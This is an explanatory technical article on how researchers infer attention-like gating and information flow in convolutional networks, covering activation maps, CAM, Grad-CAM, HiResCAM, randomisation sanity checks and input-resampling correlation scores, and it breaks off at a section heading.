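# Inferring attention-like information flow in convolutional networks from activations and perturbations

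## What attention means in a network that has no attention layer

A convolutional neural network slides small grids of learned numbers across an image, and then across its own intermediate results, to produce an output such as a category label. These networks came to dominate computer vision after 2012. That year, an eight-layer network called AlexNet far exceeded the previous best results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*).

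Most of these networks have no component that shows which parts of an image the label depends on, or which internal quantities control that dependence. Researchers have to infer both by recording activations inside the network, or by perturbing the image or the network and observing the output. They often call what they are looking for "attention", a term from psychology. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources, and concedes that the concept is far from clear or unified. In work on convolutional networks, the word has at least three meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

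### The parts of a convolutional network

A filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over every position of the image in turn, multiplies the numbers underneath by the weights and adds up the products. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns any negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums alone. The number that results at one position is a unit, and the value it takes for a given image is its activation. All the units that share a filter make up a channel. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, write the activation at row i and column j of channel k in layer l as

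x(l, k, i, j) = ReLU( [W(l, k) ⋆ X(l − 1)](i, j) )

where W is the filter, X(l − 1) is the whole set of activations in the layer below, and the star stands for convolution, the sliding and summing just described.

The network studied, VGG-16, has thirteen convolutional layers, with 64 channels in the first and 512 in the last. Max pooling between some of these layers keeps only the largest activation in each two-by-two block of a channel, which halves the channel's width and height. This reduces an image 224 pixels across to a grid 14 units across by the thirteenth layer. Fully connected layers follow, in which each unit takes input from every unit of the layer below, and the final layer has one unit per category.

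*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines a unit's receptive field as all the elements in earlier layers that may affect its value. Receptive fields grow with depth. In VGG-16, each three-by-three filter widens the field by two units of the layer below, and each pooling step doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring units. A unit in the thirteenth convolutional layer therefore has a field 196 pixels across, in an image 224 pixels across. In deeper layers, the receptive field gives almost no information about which part of a photograph mattered, because it can cover most of the image and is the same for every photograph.

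### Fixed weights and changing routes

Some convolutional networks do have a component that computes attention explicitly. Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form. A small sub-network F takes the input X and produces a score for each position. A squashing function σ turns the scores into a map A of numbers between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies every channel Z(d) by that map, position by position:

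A = σ(F(X)), G(d) = A ⊙ Z(d)

If σ is a softmax, the weights in A sum to one over the image, so that more weight in one place means less elsewhere. If it is a sigmoid, each weight lies between 0 and 1 independently of the rest. Other designs weight whole channels instead of positions. In "squeeze-and-excitation" networks, for instance, the weight on each channel depends on the activity of the other channels in the same layer. In all these cases the network computes the weights afresh for each image, and anyone can print them out. (Whether they explain the output is a separate matter; Lindsay warned in 2020 that they may not.)

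A plain convolutional network has no A to print. Training sets its weights, and afterwards every image meets the same ones. It would be natural to conclude that information must then flow through it in the same way for every image, but this is wrong, and an invented unit with two inputs is enough to show why. Let x be a quantity between 0 and 5, say the strength of some visual feature, and let c be a cue that is either present (1) or absent (0). The unit computes

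h = ReLU(x + 5c − 5)

With the cue present, the 5 and the −5 cancel and h = ReLU(x), which equals x because x is never negative. With the cue absent, h = ReLU(x − 5), which is 0 because x never exceeds 5. A feature of strength 4 therefore gives h = 4 in an image with the cue and h = 0 in an image without it, even though the weights (1 and 5) and the constant (−5) are the same for both.

The cue unit determines whether x is passed on, but it carries no information about x, because its value is the same whether x is 1 or 4. A researcher who searched the network for units that encode x would therefore miss it.

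This gating depends on the ReLU. Without it, h = x + 5c − 5, and an increase of 1 in x raises h by 1 regardless of the cue. Max pooling can also route information, since a unit that outputs the larger of x and z does not respond to small changes in x when z is much larger than x. The gate also needs both inputs inside its receptive field, so a cue in one corner of an image can gate a feature in the opposite corner only in layers deep enough for a unit's receptive field to cover both.

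Baldi and Vershynin (2023), in *The Quarks of Attention*, sort attention mechanisms by where the controlling signal comes from, what it acts on, and whether it adds or multiplies, which gives 18 combinations. The gate above belongs to what they call additive activation attention, in which a large negative signal added to a unit's summed input forces its output to zero. Ordinary networks can do this with no new parts. They need to be extended to multiply one unit's output by another's, or a connection weight by a unit's output. Every current architecture with built-in attention, including transformers, uses one or both of these multiplications. Baldi and Vershynin add that these extensions do not widen the range of functions a network can approximate, but can make the circuit smaller or learning easier.

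The additive version is also cruder, because it can suppress a signal but cannot directly scale one up. With a half-strength cue (c = 0.5), the gate turns x = 4 into 1.5 and x = 2 into 0, whereas multiplication would give 2 and 1. The gate also leaks if x goes out of range, since x = 7 would come through as 2 with no cue. Some authors would not call this attention. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), a primer, reserves that word for modulation with normalised weights, which tends to have a single focus, and uses "gating" where a signal can open or close every unit at once.

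### Three meanings of the word

In one common usage, attention means the regions of the image that an output depends on. Lai and colleagues call such maps "post-hoc attention" because researchers extract them from a network after training. One method traces a category's score back to the pixels that most affect it. Another squares the activations at each position and sums them over channels. The second method produces a map that resembles the map A of an attention layer, but the network doesn't multiply anything by it.

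Attention can also mean activity in a unit that changes how much other parts of the input affect the output, as c does in the gate. This meaning is the closest to the one in neuroscience, where attending to a location typically raises the firing rates of the neurons that represent it, by 20 to 30 per cent according to the work that Lindsay reviews. "Attention-like signal" will refer to this kind of activity.

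Psychologists measure attention by behaviour. People detect a target better where a cue has led them to expect it than elsewhere, even if their eyes don't move. This difference is called the cueing effect. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024), in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, reported cueing effects in a network without limited attentional resources. Their *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025) examined the network's individual units.

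These can differ. Suppose the output is just h, and take an image with x = 4 and the cue present. Covering either the feature or the cue reduces the output to 0, so a map of important regions highlights both without showing that one supplies the content and the other controls the gate. Now take an image with x = 4 and no cue. Covering the feature changes nothing because the gate has already blocked it, and there is no cue to cover. The map is blank, even though the gate still determines whether the feature reaches the output.

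A cueing effect does not require a gate. For example, a detector might report a target whenever x + 2c is greater than 3, where x is the evidence from the image and c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. It would report a faint target with x = 2 only when the cue is present, so it would detect cued targets better. The cue adds a fixed amount to the sum and does not change how much x counts. The cue also causes false alarms, because a stray x of 1.5 is reported as a target when the cue is present. In *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, Chapman and Denison (2025) attribute the cueing benefit in the trained networks largely to learned associations that improved the decision about whether a target was present, and much less to changes in how the networks first represented the image.

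The main methods differ accordingly in which meaning they bear on.

| What the researcher does | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Maps the strength of activations over the image | Where features respond, as a stand-in for the regions the output depends on |
| Covers or replaces parts of the image | The regions the output depends on |
| Correlates units with the output over many altered copies of an image | Which units vary together with the output; these are candidates for modulating units |
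| Traces flow from layer to layer | The routes by which regions reach the output |
| Silences a unit or replaces its activation | The effect of that unit; modulation only if other inputs vary as well |
| Adds a known attention signal to a trained network | What modulation of a chosen kind would do to performance |
| Trains a network on a cueing task | The behavioural benefit of a cue |

### Tuning, influence and contribution

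The tuning of a unit or channel describes which inputs make it respond. Its influence is the change in the output when someone changes its activation. Neither determines the other. A unit may respond only to dogs and still have no influence on the label "dog", because its outgoing weights are near zero, its effects along different paths cancel, or a later ReLU is inactive. The x unit in the gate is an example of the last case. Its tuning is the same in every image, but its influence on h is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when the cue is absent. Influence therefore depends on the input as well as the unit, so a single figure for "the influence of unit 212" is always an average over some set of images.

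In 2018, Lindsay and Miller compared the tuning of channels in VGG-16 with their influence on the classifier. For tuning, they took a channel's mean activation on images of one category, subtracted its mean over all images and divided by the standard deviation, using 35 images from each of 20 categories. For influence, they used gradients, which give the effect of a very small change, to calculate how each channel's activation would have to change to push the classifier towards the category. The correlation between tuning and influence rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to about 0.5 in the late ones, which was higher than in shuffled data but left most of the variation unexplained. Even in the last four convolutional layers, some channels that strongly preferred a category had weak or negative gradient values for it. A negative value means that slightly increasing the channel's activation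 would make the network less likely to choose that category.

A unit's contribution is its share of an output for one particular input, and it depends on both how active the unit is and what its activity does. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, describe it as the composition of a receptive field (what drives the unit) with a projective field (what the unit drives). One simple score for it multiplies activation by gradient. In the gate, with x = 4 and the cue present, that score is 4 × 1 = 4 for x and 1 × 5 = 5 for c, which add up to the output of 4 when combined with the constant of −5. Contributions can be negative even though activations after a ReLU cannot. In their study of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, Melander and colleagues stress that a highly active unit may therefore be lowering the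 output, which a picture of its activations would not show.

### Observing a unit and intervening on it

Observing a unit means recording its activation as the images vary, while intervening on it means setting its activation to a chosen value, leaving everything else up to that point unchanged, and then running the later layers. Only an intervention measures the unit's influence directly, though a gradient predicts the effect of a very small intervention.

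If we add to the gate a unit d that copies the cue and has no outgoing connections, d correlates with h exactly as strongly as c does over any set of images, so recording activations cannot show which of the two affects h. Setting c to zero shuts the gate, while setting d to zero leaves h unchanged. Deleting the cue from the image changes both c and d, so this intervention on the input is still only observational with respect to those two units and cannot distinguish their effects on h.

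Interventions have their own difficulties. A large intervention can have a different effect from the one the gradient predicts. With x = 4 and the cue present, based on the gradient, removing c should lower h by 5, but h can only fall by 4 before it reaches zero. Redundancy can also hide a unit's influence. If a later unit takes the larger of two equal inputs, silencing only one of them doesn't change its output.

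The choice of output also matters. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) presented evidence that silencing channels highly selective for one class did no more damage to a network than silencing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the more selective channels tended to matter less (a rank correlation of −0.428). A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), measured accuracy for each class and found that silencing a single unit often seriously reduced accuracy on a few classes, which the overall average hides. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributed the conflicting results in this area partly to silencing units one at a time.

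An attention-like signal must change how other units affect the output, and many units raise or lower the output without doing so. To test whether the effect of x depends on the cue c, we measure the output at x = 0 and x = 4, both with the cue present and with it absent. We then take the change in output with the cue present and subtract the change with it absent. The result is 4 − 0 = 4 for the gate. For the sum x + 2c it is 4 − 4 = 0, and it would still be 0 if the coefficient of c were larger.

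The number is the same if x and c trade places, so this test can't show which one modulates the other. The result is equally consistent with h detecting the combination of feature and cue. To call c the cue and x the content, a researcher needs further evidence, for example that later layers use the graded values of x, or that the same c also gates many other features.

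## Reading attention from activation maps

The cheapest way to look for attention in a convolutional network is to run it once on an image, record the activations in one layer and add them up at each position. This produces a small heat map, which researchers enlarge and lay over the photograph. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, gave a general formula for such maps. If A(k, i, j) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and the layer has C channels, the map is

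F(i, j) = |A(1, i, j)|^p + |A(2, i, j)|^p + … + |A(C, i, j)|^p

The paper states its assumption that the absolute value of a unit's activation indicates how important the unit is for a given image. The researcher chooses the power p to which these absolute values are raised before they are summed. With p = 1, the map is the sum of the absolute values themselves, and higher powers give more weight to the strongest units.

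Here is an invented layer with two channels on a grid of two by two positions:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Map with p = 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Map with p = 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The network is the same in both rows. With p = 1, the peak is at the top right, where two units are moderately active. With p = 2, it moves to the top left, where one unit is very active.

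In real networks, these maps often highlight plausible regions. In a face-recognition network that Zagoruyko and Komodakis examined in 2016, the middle layers were most active around the eyes, nose and lips, and the top layers over the whole face. They also reported that the maps of more accurate networks matched the positions of objects more closely. These observations show where features respond, but they don't establish whether the output depends on those places.

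### Training a student on a teacher's maps

Zagoruyko and Komodakis's main evidence for their maps came from training a small network (the student) to classify images correctly while producing maps similar to those of a larger, already trained network (the teacher). They divided each map by its length so that only its pattern counted. The p = 2 map above has length √147, or about 12.1, and becomes 0.74, 0.66, 0.08 and 0.08. They then added the distance between the student's and the teacher's normalised maps, at several layers, to the student's usual training loss.

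The table lists their median test errors on CIFAR-10 over five runs, in per cent. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers after it are the network's depth and width. In distillation, an older technique, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities.

| Student / teacher | Student alone | Map matching | Distillation | Both | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
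| Thin / wide Network-in-Network | 9.38 | 8.93 | 8.55 | 8.33 | 7.28 |
| WRN-16-1 / WRN-16-2 | 8.77 | 7.93 | 7.41 | 7.51 | 6.31 |
| WRN-16-1 / WRN-40-1 | 8.77 | 8.25 | 8.39 | 8.01 | 6.58 |
| WRN-16-2 / WRN-40-2 | 6.31 | 5.85 | 6.08 | 5.71 | 5.23 |

Matching the maps lowered the error for every pair, though distillation alone did better for two of the four. Matching the full activations, channel by channel, helped much less (by 0.07 to 0.33 points). On ImageNet, map matching reduced the top-1 error of an 18-layer ResNet from 30.4 to 29.3 per cent, with a 34-layer teacher at 26.1, and distillation gave no benefit. When they fine-tuned the same student on photographs of birds, both methods cut the error from 28.5 to 27 per cent. On indoor scenes, map matching cut it from 28.2 to 27.1, and distillation only to 28.1. (The paper's prose has these two datasets the other way round from its table.)

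A gain like this shows that the maps contain information a student can use, but it is weak evidence about where the teacher attends. Suppose a teacher recognises boats mainly from the water around them, but also has many units that respond strongly to hulls. Its map would peak on the hull, and a student could well benefit from matching that map.

Changing the formula for the attention map made little difference to the student's error. For the pair WRN-16-1 and WRN-16-2, the error was 7.99 with p = 1, 7.93 with p = 2, 8.09 with p = 4, and 8.08 when the map kept only the strongest channel at each position. These maps can peak in different places, as the small example shows, so we can't use the training gain to tell which of them locates the teacher's attention.

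Some of the benefit may also not come from the teacher. In single runs on a small network, training the student to match the teacher's gradients with respect to the image lowered the error from 13.5 to 12.1 per cent. A rule that used no teacher, and only required the gradient map of a mirrored image to be the mirror image of the original map, lowered it to 11.8. Matching activation maps lowered it most, to 11.2. A more telling control would train students on plain outlines of the objects, which contain the same hint about location but no information about the teacher.

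The value of matching a map also depends on the task. In 2019, Lai and colleagues compared several kinds of network attention, including the p = 2 map, with records of where people looked. Closer agreement with human gaze was associated with better performance at outlining prominent objects and telling similar bird species apart. Forcing agreement brought little improvement in action recognition.

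### Rescaling and readout

The assumption that large activations mark important units fails for two separate reasons, and we can demonstrate both without running an experiment.

The size of an activation is partly arbitrary. Because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times larger on every image. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 10, later units receive the same input as before, so the network's function is unchanged. In a convolutional layer, we have to rescale a whole channel, because its units share a filter. Max pooling doesn't interfere, since multiplying all the values it compares by 10 also multiplies their maximum by 10. Where batch normalisation (a step that standardises each channel's sums and then applies a learned scale and offset) comes before the ReLU, we multiply that scale and offset by 10 instead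 of the incoming weights and bias.

Doing this to channel 2 in the example turns its activations into 0, 20, 10 and 0. The p = 2 map changes from 9, 8, 1, 1 to 9, 404, 100, 1. The peak moves to the top right, and the bottom left now looks far more important than the top left, even though the network's output for every possible image is the same as before. Normalising the whole map afterwards doesn't help, because the proportions within it have changed.

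Rescaling invalidates every score that compares raw activations across channels, including all the maps above and any ranking of units by their activation on a single image. It also invalidates the gradient at a unit, which falls to a tenth when the activation grows tenfold. The product of activation and gradient stays the same because the two changes cancel. The tuning measure that Lindsay and Miller used is also unaffected, because it standardises each channel against its own mean and spread. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect before and after rescaling.

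Trained networks don't have random scales. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to balance a unit's incoming weights against its outgoing ones, so activation size might track importance fairly well in practice. But this would depend on how people train networks, so researchers would have to measure it for each kind of network.

The other problem is that activations in one layer do not determine how the later layers use them. Take two networks with identical weights up to some layer and different weights after it. Their activations in that layer agree on every image, and so does any score computed from those activations alone. Suppose the output of one network is the sum of channel 1 over all positions minus the sum of channel 2, while the output of the other is the sum of channel 2 only. The contributions of the four positions are then:

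| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 minus channel 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Channel 2 only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Both networks output 3, but the top right contributes nothing in one and two thirds of the total in the other. This difference does not appear in any activation map of this layer.

The same thing happens inside a single classifier. Its "cat" and "dog" scores are two readouts of the same activations, so an activation map is identical for both. Standardising the units doesn't solve this problem, so the readout argument also applies to tuning scores and to decoders that a researcher trains to extract information from the layer. A score can avoid the problem only if it includes something about the output, such as a gradient, the outgoing weights, or the output's value over many inputs.

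### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, got round the readout problem by making the readout very simple. They removed the fully connected layers from several networks and replaced them with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its average over all positions, followed by a single linear layer. Let w(k, c) be the weight from channel k to class c. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, the score for the class is

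S(c) = Σₖ w(k, c) Σᵢⱼ A(k, i, j) = Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ w(k, c) A(k, i, j) ]

The second form only swaps the order of the two sums. The values of the expression in square brackets, one for each position, form the class activation map, or CAM. They add up exactly to the class score because Zhou and colleagues set the output layer's bias to zero after finding that it hardly affected accuracy. The two rows of contributions in the last table are CAMs for two classes with weights (1, −1) and (0, 1).

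Neither argument counts against this map. If a channel's activations grow tenfold, its outgoing weights shrink to a tenth, which cancels the change. If the readout changes, the weights in the formula change too. However, the map is exact only within limits.

A class's map accounts for that class's raw score, but the network's decision depends on how the scores compare. Suppose we add 1 to the weight that every class gives to channel 1. Each class's map rises by 3, 2, 0 and 1 at the four positions and each score rises by 6, but the probabilities stay the same because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. Subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map is therefore a safer way to explain why the network predicted "dog" and not "cat".

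The map also decomposes the score over positions in the last grid of activations, but researchers usually want to know about pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls going from grid positions to pixels a "huge leap of trust", though it notes that convolutional networks roughly preserve location. A deep unit's receptive field can cover most of the image, so a high value at one grid position does not show which part of the image produced it.

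A more basic limit for inferring attention is that a CAM cannot show whether one part of the image gates another. The map is exact because the readout is a plain sum, which cannot gate anything. Any gating must happen in earlier layers, and its result is already part of the activations used to compute the map. A CAM can show that a region contributed 3 to the "dog" score, but not that a cue elsewhere in the image enabled that contribution.

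In the 2015 experiments, the change of architecture raised the top-5 error on ImageNet from 11.4 to 12.2 per cent for a VGG network and from 19.5 to 26.3 per cent for AlexNet (20.9 per cent with two extra convolutional layers). The map also explains the modified network rather than the original, which may rely on different features. This is less of a problem for later architectures such as ResNets and DenseNets, which already end in average pooling and a linear layer.

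### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a similar map for networks with any kind of readout. In place of the weight w(k, c) they used the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's units, averaged over its Z positions:

α(k, c) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S(c)/∂A(k, i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ α(k, c) A(k, i, j) )

In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM reproduces the CAM, apart from a constant factor and the negative values that the final ReLU removes. In other networks, the map's values no longer add up to the score. If the readout has several layers, the gradient describes only the readout's response to very small changes. Averaging the gradient over positions distorts the map even when the readout is a single linear layer, if that layer gives different positions different weights.

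For example, suppose we use channel 1 alone, with activations of 3, 2, 0 and 1, and the output layer gives the four positions weights of 0, 4, 0 and 0. The score is 8, all of it from the top right. The average gradient is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is 3, 2, 0, 1. The map peaks at the top left, which has a weight of 0 and adds nothing to the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then sums over channels. In the example this gives 0, 8, 0, 0. When a network ends in one fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, so the products are the terms that the network adds up to get the score. Draelos and Carin note that their proof does not extend to networks with several fully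 connected layers, such as the original VGG-16.

In 2020, they measured how far Grad-CAM and HiResCAM diverge, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They treated the products just described as the true record of the locations each network used. Grad-CAM's mean distance from that record ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance was 0 by definition.

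Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. It also overlapped better with the outlined objects on average (for the ResNet, 31.8 against 29.1 per cent). Draelos and Carin argue that overlap does not test faithfulness, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct map would then highlight the tracks. The same objection applies to the localisation results that made CAM and Grad-CAM popular. Draelos and Carin also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for a finding in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

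Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network whose output cannot depend on part of the image. They modified VGG-16 so that the last convolutional layer fed straight into the first fully connected layer, and fixed at zero all the weights from the lower nine of the convolutional layer's fourteen rows. Because receptive fields overlap, the upper five rows still carried some information from the part of the image covered by the lower nine. But the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image's area, could not affect the output. The network still reached 87.0 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Grad-CAM and other CAM methods that use one coefficient for a whole channel highlighted objects in this disconnected strip. HiResCAM avoids this error because the gradient at a disconnected position is zero.

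The evidence for Grad-CAM is weaker than its popularity might suggest. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues compared its maps with the effect of covering patches of the image and found a rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 images. The correlation was lower for CAM (0.208) and for guided backpropagation (0.168), which traces gradients back to the pixels and discards negative ones on the way, but 0.254 is still low for two methods that are supposed to measure the same thing.

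Selvaraju and colleagues also altered images imperceptibly until VGG-16 classified a photograph of a dog and a cat as an airliner with near certainty. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the animals. They present this as robustness, but it could equally be a warning, since the maps barely changed when the network's output changed completely.

The method has still been useful. Maps suggested that a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses was relying on faces and hairstyles. When Selvaraju and colleagues retrained it on images balanced by gender, its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent, which supported this hypothesis.

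The table shows how each score fares against the rescaling and readout arguments.

| Score | After rescaling one channel | After changing only the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or maximum of activations, any power | Changes | Stays the same |
| Tuning, standardised for each unit | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Gradient at a unit | Changes | Changes |
| CAM | Stays the same | Changes with the weights |
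| Grad-CAM | Stays the same | Changes only if a channel's average gradient does |
| HiResCAM | Stays the same | Changes with the weights; exact for one linear layer |

A good score should stay the same in the middle column, where the network's function does not change, and change in the last column, where the function does. Grad-CAM only partly meets the second requirement. In the earlier example, weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 would give the same map as 0, 4, 0, 0, although the score would then depend on three positions instead of one.

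### Tests with randomised weights

One experiment that follows from the readout argument is to destroy what the upper layers have learned and check whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for several methods of mapping important pixels. Starting from the output layer, they replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network with random numbers, block by block, until no learned weights remained. After each step they compared the map with the original. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels to over 95 per cent training accuracy and compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

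The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing the test. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

Other methods gave mixed results. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values produced maps in which a bird was still recognisable after many blocks had been randomised, because the image itself is part of the product. But the signs in those maps were scrambled, and a rank correlation that accounted for sign fell to about zero almost at once. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure, since on a standard index of structural similarity its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

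A map that sums activations in the last convolutional layer would do worse than any of these at the first step. Randomising the output layer cannot change the map, because its calculation doesn't involve that layer.

Later work has questioned how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the results depend on the data. On purpose-built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the experimenter randomises the weights.

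Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise do extremely well in the test, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. They also found that guided backpropagation, which fails the test, predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image better than plain gradients, which pass it.

They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no readout can use it, whether trained or random. When they kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomised everything above, the lake and grass in their examples remained irrelevant, and much of the structure on faces and hats was preserved. Channels with large activations also tend to keep contributing strongly, because a large activation multiplied by a random weight usually gives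 a large product.

The readout argument has a limit, because activations constrain which places the output depends on even though they don't determine them. We can rule out a region to which the lower layers do not respond, and if we know nothing else about the network, a strongly active region is more likely to matter than a weakly active one. Binder and colleagues therefore object to using the test to rank methods, but do not dispute that a good map should depend on what the network has learned.

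### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations mostly remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and check whether the output falls. No method has consistently done best in them. *CASE* (2025) introduced a new method of the same family and found no significant difference between it and Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. On a VGG network, three existing methods beat the new method.

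*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) examined three architectures across 90 model states of differing accuracy. It applied Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, along with CRAFT, a method that extracts recurring concepts from activations. For both methods, the correlation between a map's values and the effect of altering the image showed no consistent trend with accuracy. Evidently, a map that fits an object more closely does not necessarily give a better picture of what the network uses, even though better networks were observed in 2016 to have maps that fit objects more closely.

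Sharp maps can also mislead, as the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes in general terms. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) gives an example from 200 test images of hands. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights positions unequally when it averages the gradients, gave compact maps around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps spread over the whole hand and beyond. When only the highlighted region stayed visible, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97.4 per cent with Grad-CAM++ and 53.7 per cent with Grad-CAM. This test favours large maps because they leave more of the image visible. But Grad-CAM also did better when pixels were removed in groups, in the order the map ranked them, a test in which the size of the highlighted region matters less. *AgroVisNet* (2026) also reports better results for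 Grad-CAM on photographs of diseased leaves, with average falls of 41.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 61.6 per cent for Grad-CAM++.

The tests are also in dispute. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, found that the ranking of methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the removed pixels. It compared Grad-CAM with methods that require attention layers, so its rankings may not apply to plain convolutional networks. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and one of those methods produced noticeably different maps despite similar overall scores.

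## Correlating units with the output over resampled inputs

Raw activations are a poor guide to importance because their scale is partly arbitrary and they don't reflect the later layers. The correlation between a channel's activation and the network's output over many inputs avoids both problems, because it stays the same when the channel's scale changes and can change when the readout does. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*. They made many slightly altered copies of one photograph, a procedure known as input resampling, and looked for channels whose activation rose and fell with the output.

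Lengerich and colleagues make two large claims in a short workshop paper with small experiments. They claim that the correlation picks out channels with a large influence on the output, and that comparing the correlation ranking with a second one suggests a way to study a network's "internal attention mechanisms". They only observed channels and never silenced or changed any, so both claims depend on how well correlation indicates influence.

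### The procedure

The method makes 50 copies of the photograph, multiplying every pixel in each copy by its own random factor drawn from 1 + N(0, 0.1), a normal distribution centred on 1. The paper doesn't specify whether 0.1 is the standard deviation or the variance, and the calculations below treat it as the standard deviation. A pixel with a value of 200 falls between 180 and 220 about two-thirds of the time, and a pixel with a value of 20 falls between 18 and 22 equally often. A pixel with a value of 0 stays at 0 in every copy.

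The network processes all the copies, which gives an output oᵢ and an activation zᵢ of each channel for copy i. (Lengerich and colleagues call a channel a neuron.) The first score, activation-output correlation, is the ordinary correlation coefficient without its sign:

I = | n Σ zᵢoᵢ − (Σ zᵢ)(Σ oᵢ) | / √( [n Σ zᵢ² − (Σ zᵢ)²] × [n Σ oᵢ² − (Σ oᵢ)²] )

Here n is 50 and the sums run over the copies. A score of 1 means that the activation and the output lie exactly on a straight line. A channel's activation is a grid of numbers, and the paper doesn't specify how to reduce that grid to the single number zᵢ. Averaging over positions is an obvious choice, but it could hide a unit that matters at only one position.

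The second score is activation precision. In statistics, precision is the inverse of the variance, so a steady channel has high precision. Lengerich and colleagues reason that all 50 copies have the same correct label, so a perfect network would give the same output for each of them. A channel that also stays steady should then encode a feature that generalises. They first discard channels whose activation is below a threshold λ, since a silent channel is perfectly steady. For the rest they give this formula, where r and c run over the R rows and C columns of the grid:

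I = (1/RC) Σᵣ Σ꜀ 1 / ( Σᵢ zᵢ[r, c]² − (Σᵢ zᵢ[r, c])² )

The denominator is not a variance, because the first sum lacks the factor n that it has in the correlation formula. Suppose an activation is 2 in all 50 copies. Its variance is 0, but the printed expression gives 200 − 10,000 = −9,800. Whenever activations stay well away from zero, the second term is much larger than the first, so the scores are negative and the strongest channels rank highest, almost regardless of how steady they are. This is probably an error in the write-up, since the text describes a penalty on variance and the released code may compute one. If the experiments did use the printed formula, the results reported for precision reflect strength of activation instead.

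Even with the right formula, multiplying a channel by ten divides its precision by a hundred, so the rescaling argument counts against precision. A channel with no incoming weights and a constant value of 5 would have infinite precision although it encodes nothing about the image. A few positions with very low variance can also dominate the average. If the variance is 0.001 at one position and 1 at the other 99, the average precision is about 11, compared with 1 if the variance were 1 everywhere. Precision also doesn't measure whether later layers use the channel, because the output doesn't appear in the formula.

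The last step maps channels to image regions. For each of the five top-ranked channels in a layer, the method sets all other activations in the layer to zero, then works back to the pixels by undoing the pooling, applying the ReLU and applying the filters backwards. This "deconvolutional" procedure, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014, yields the patch of the photograph that drove the channel.

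### The APPLE baselines

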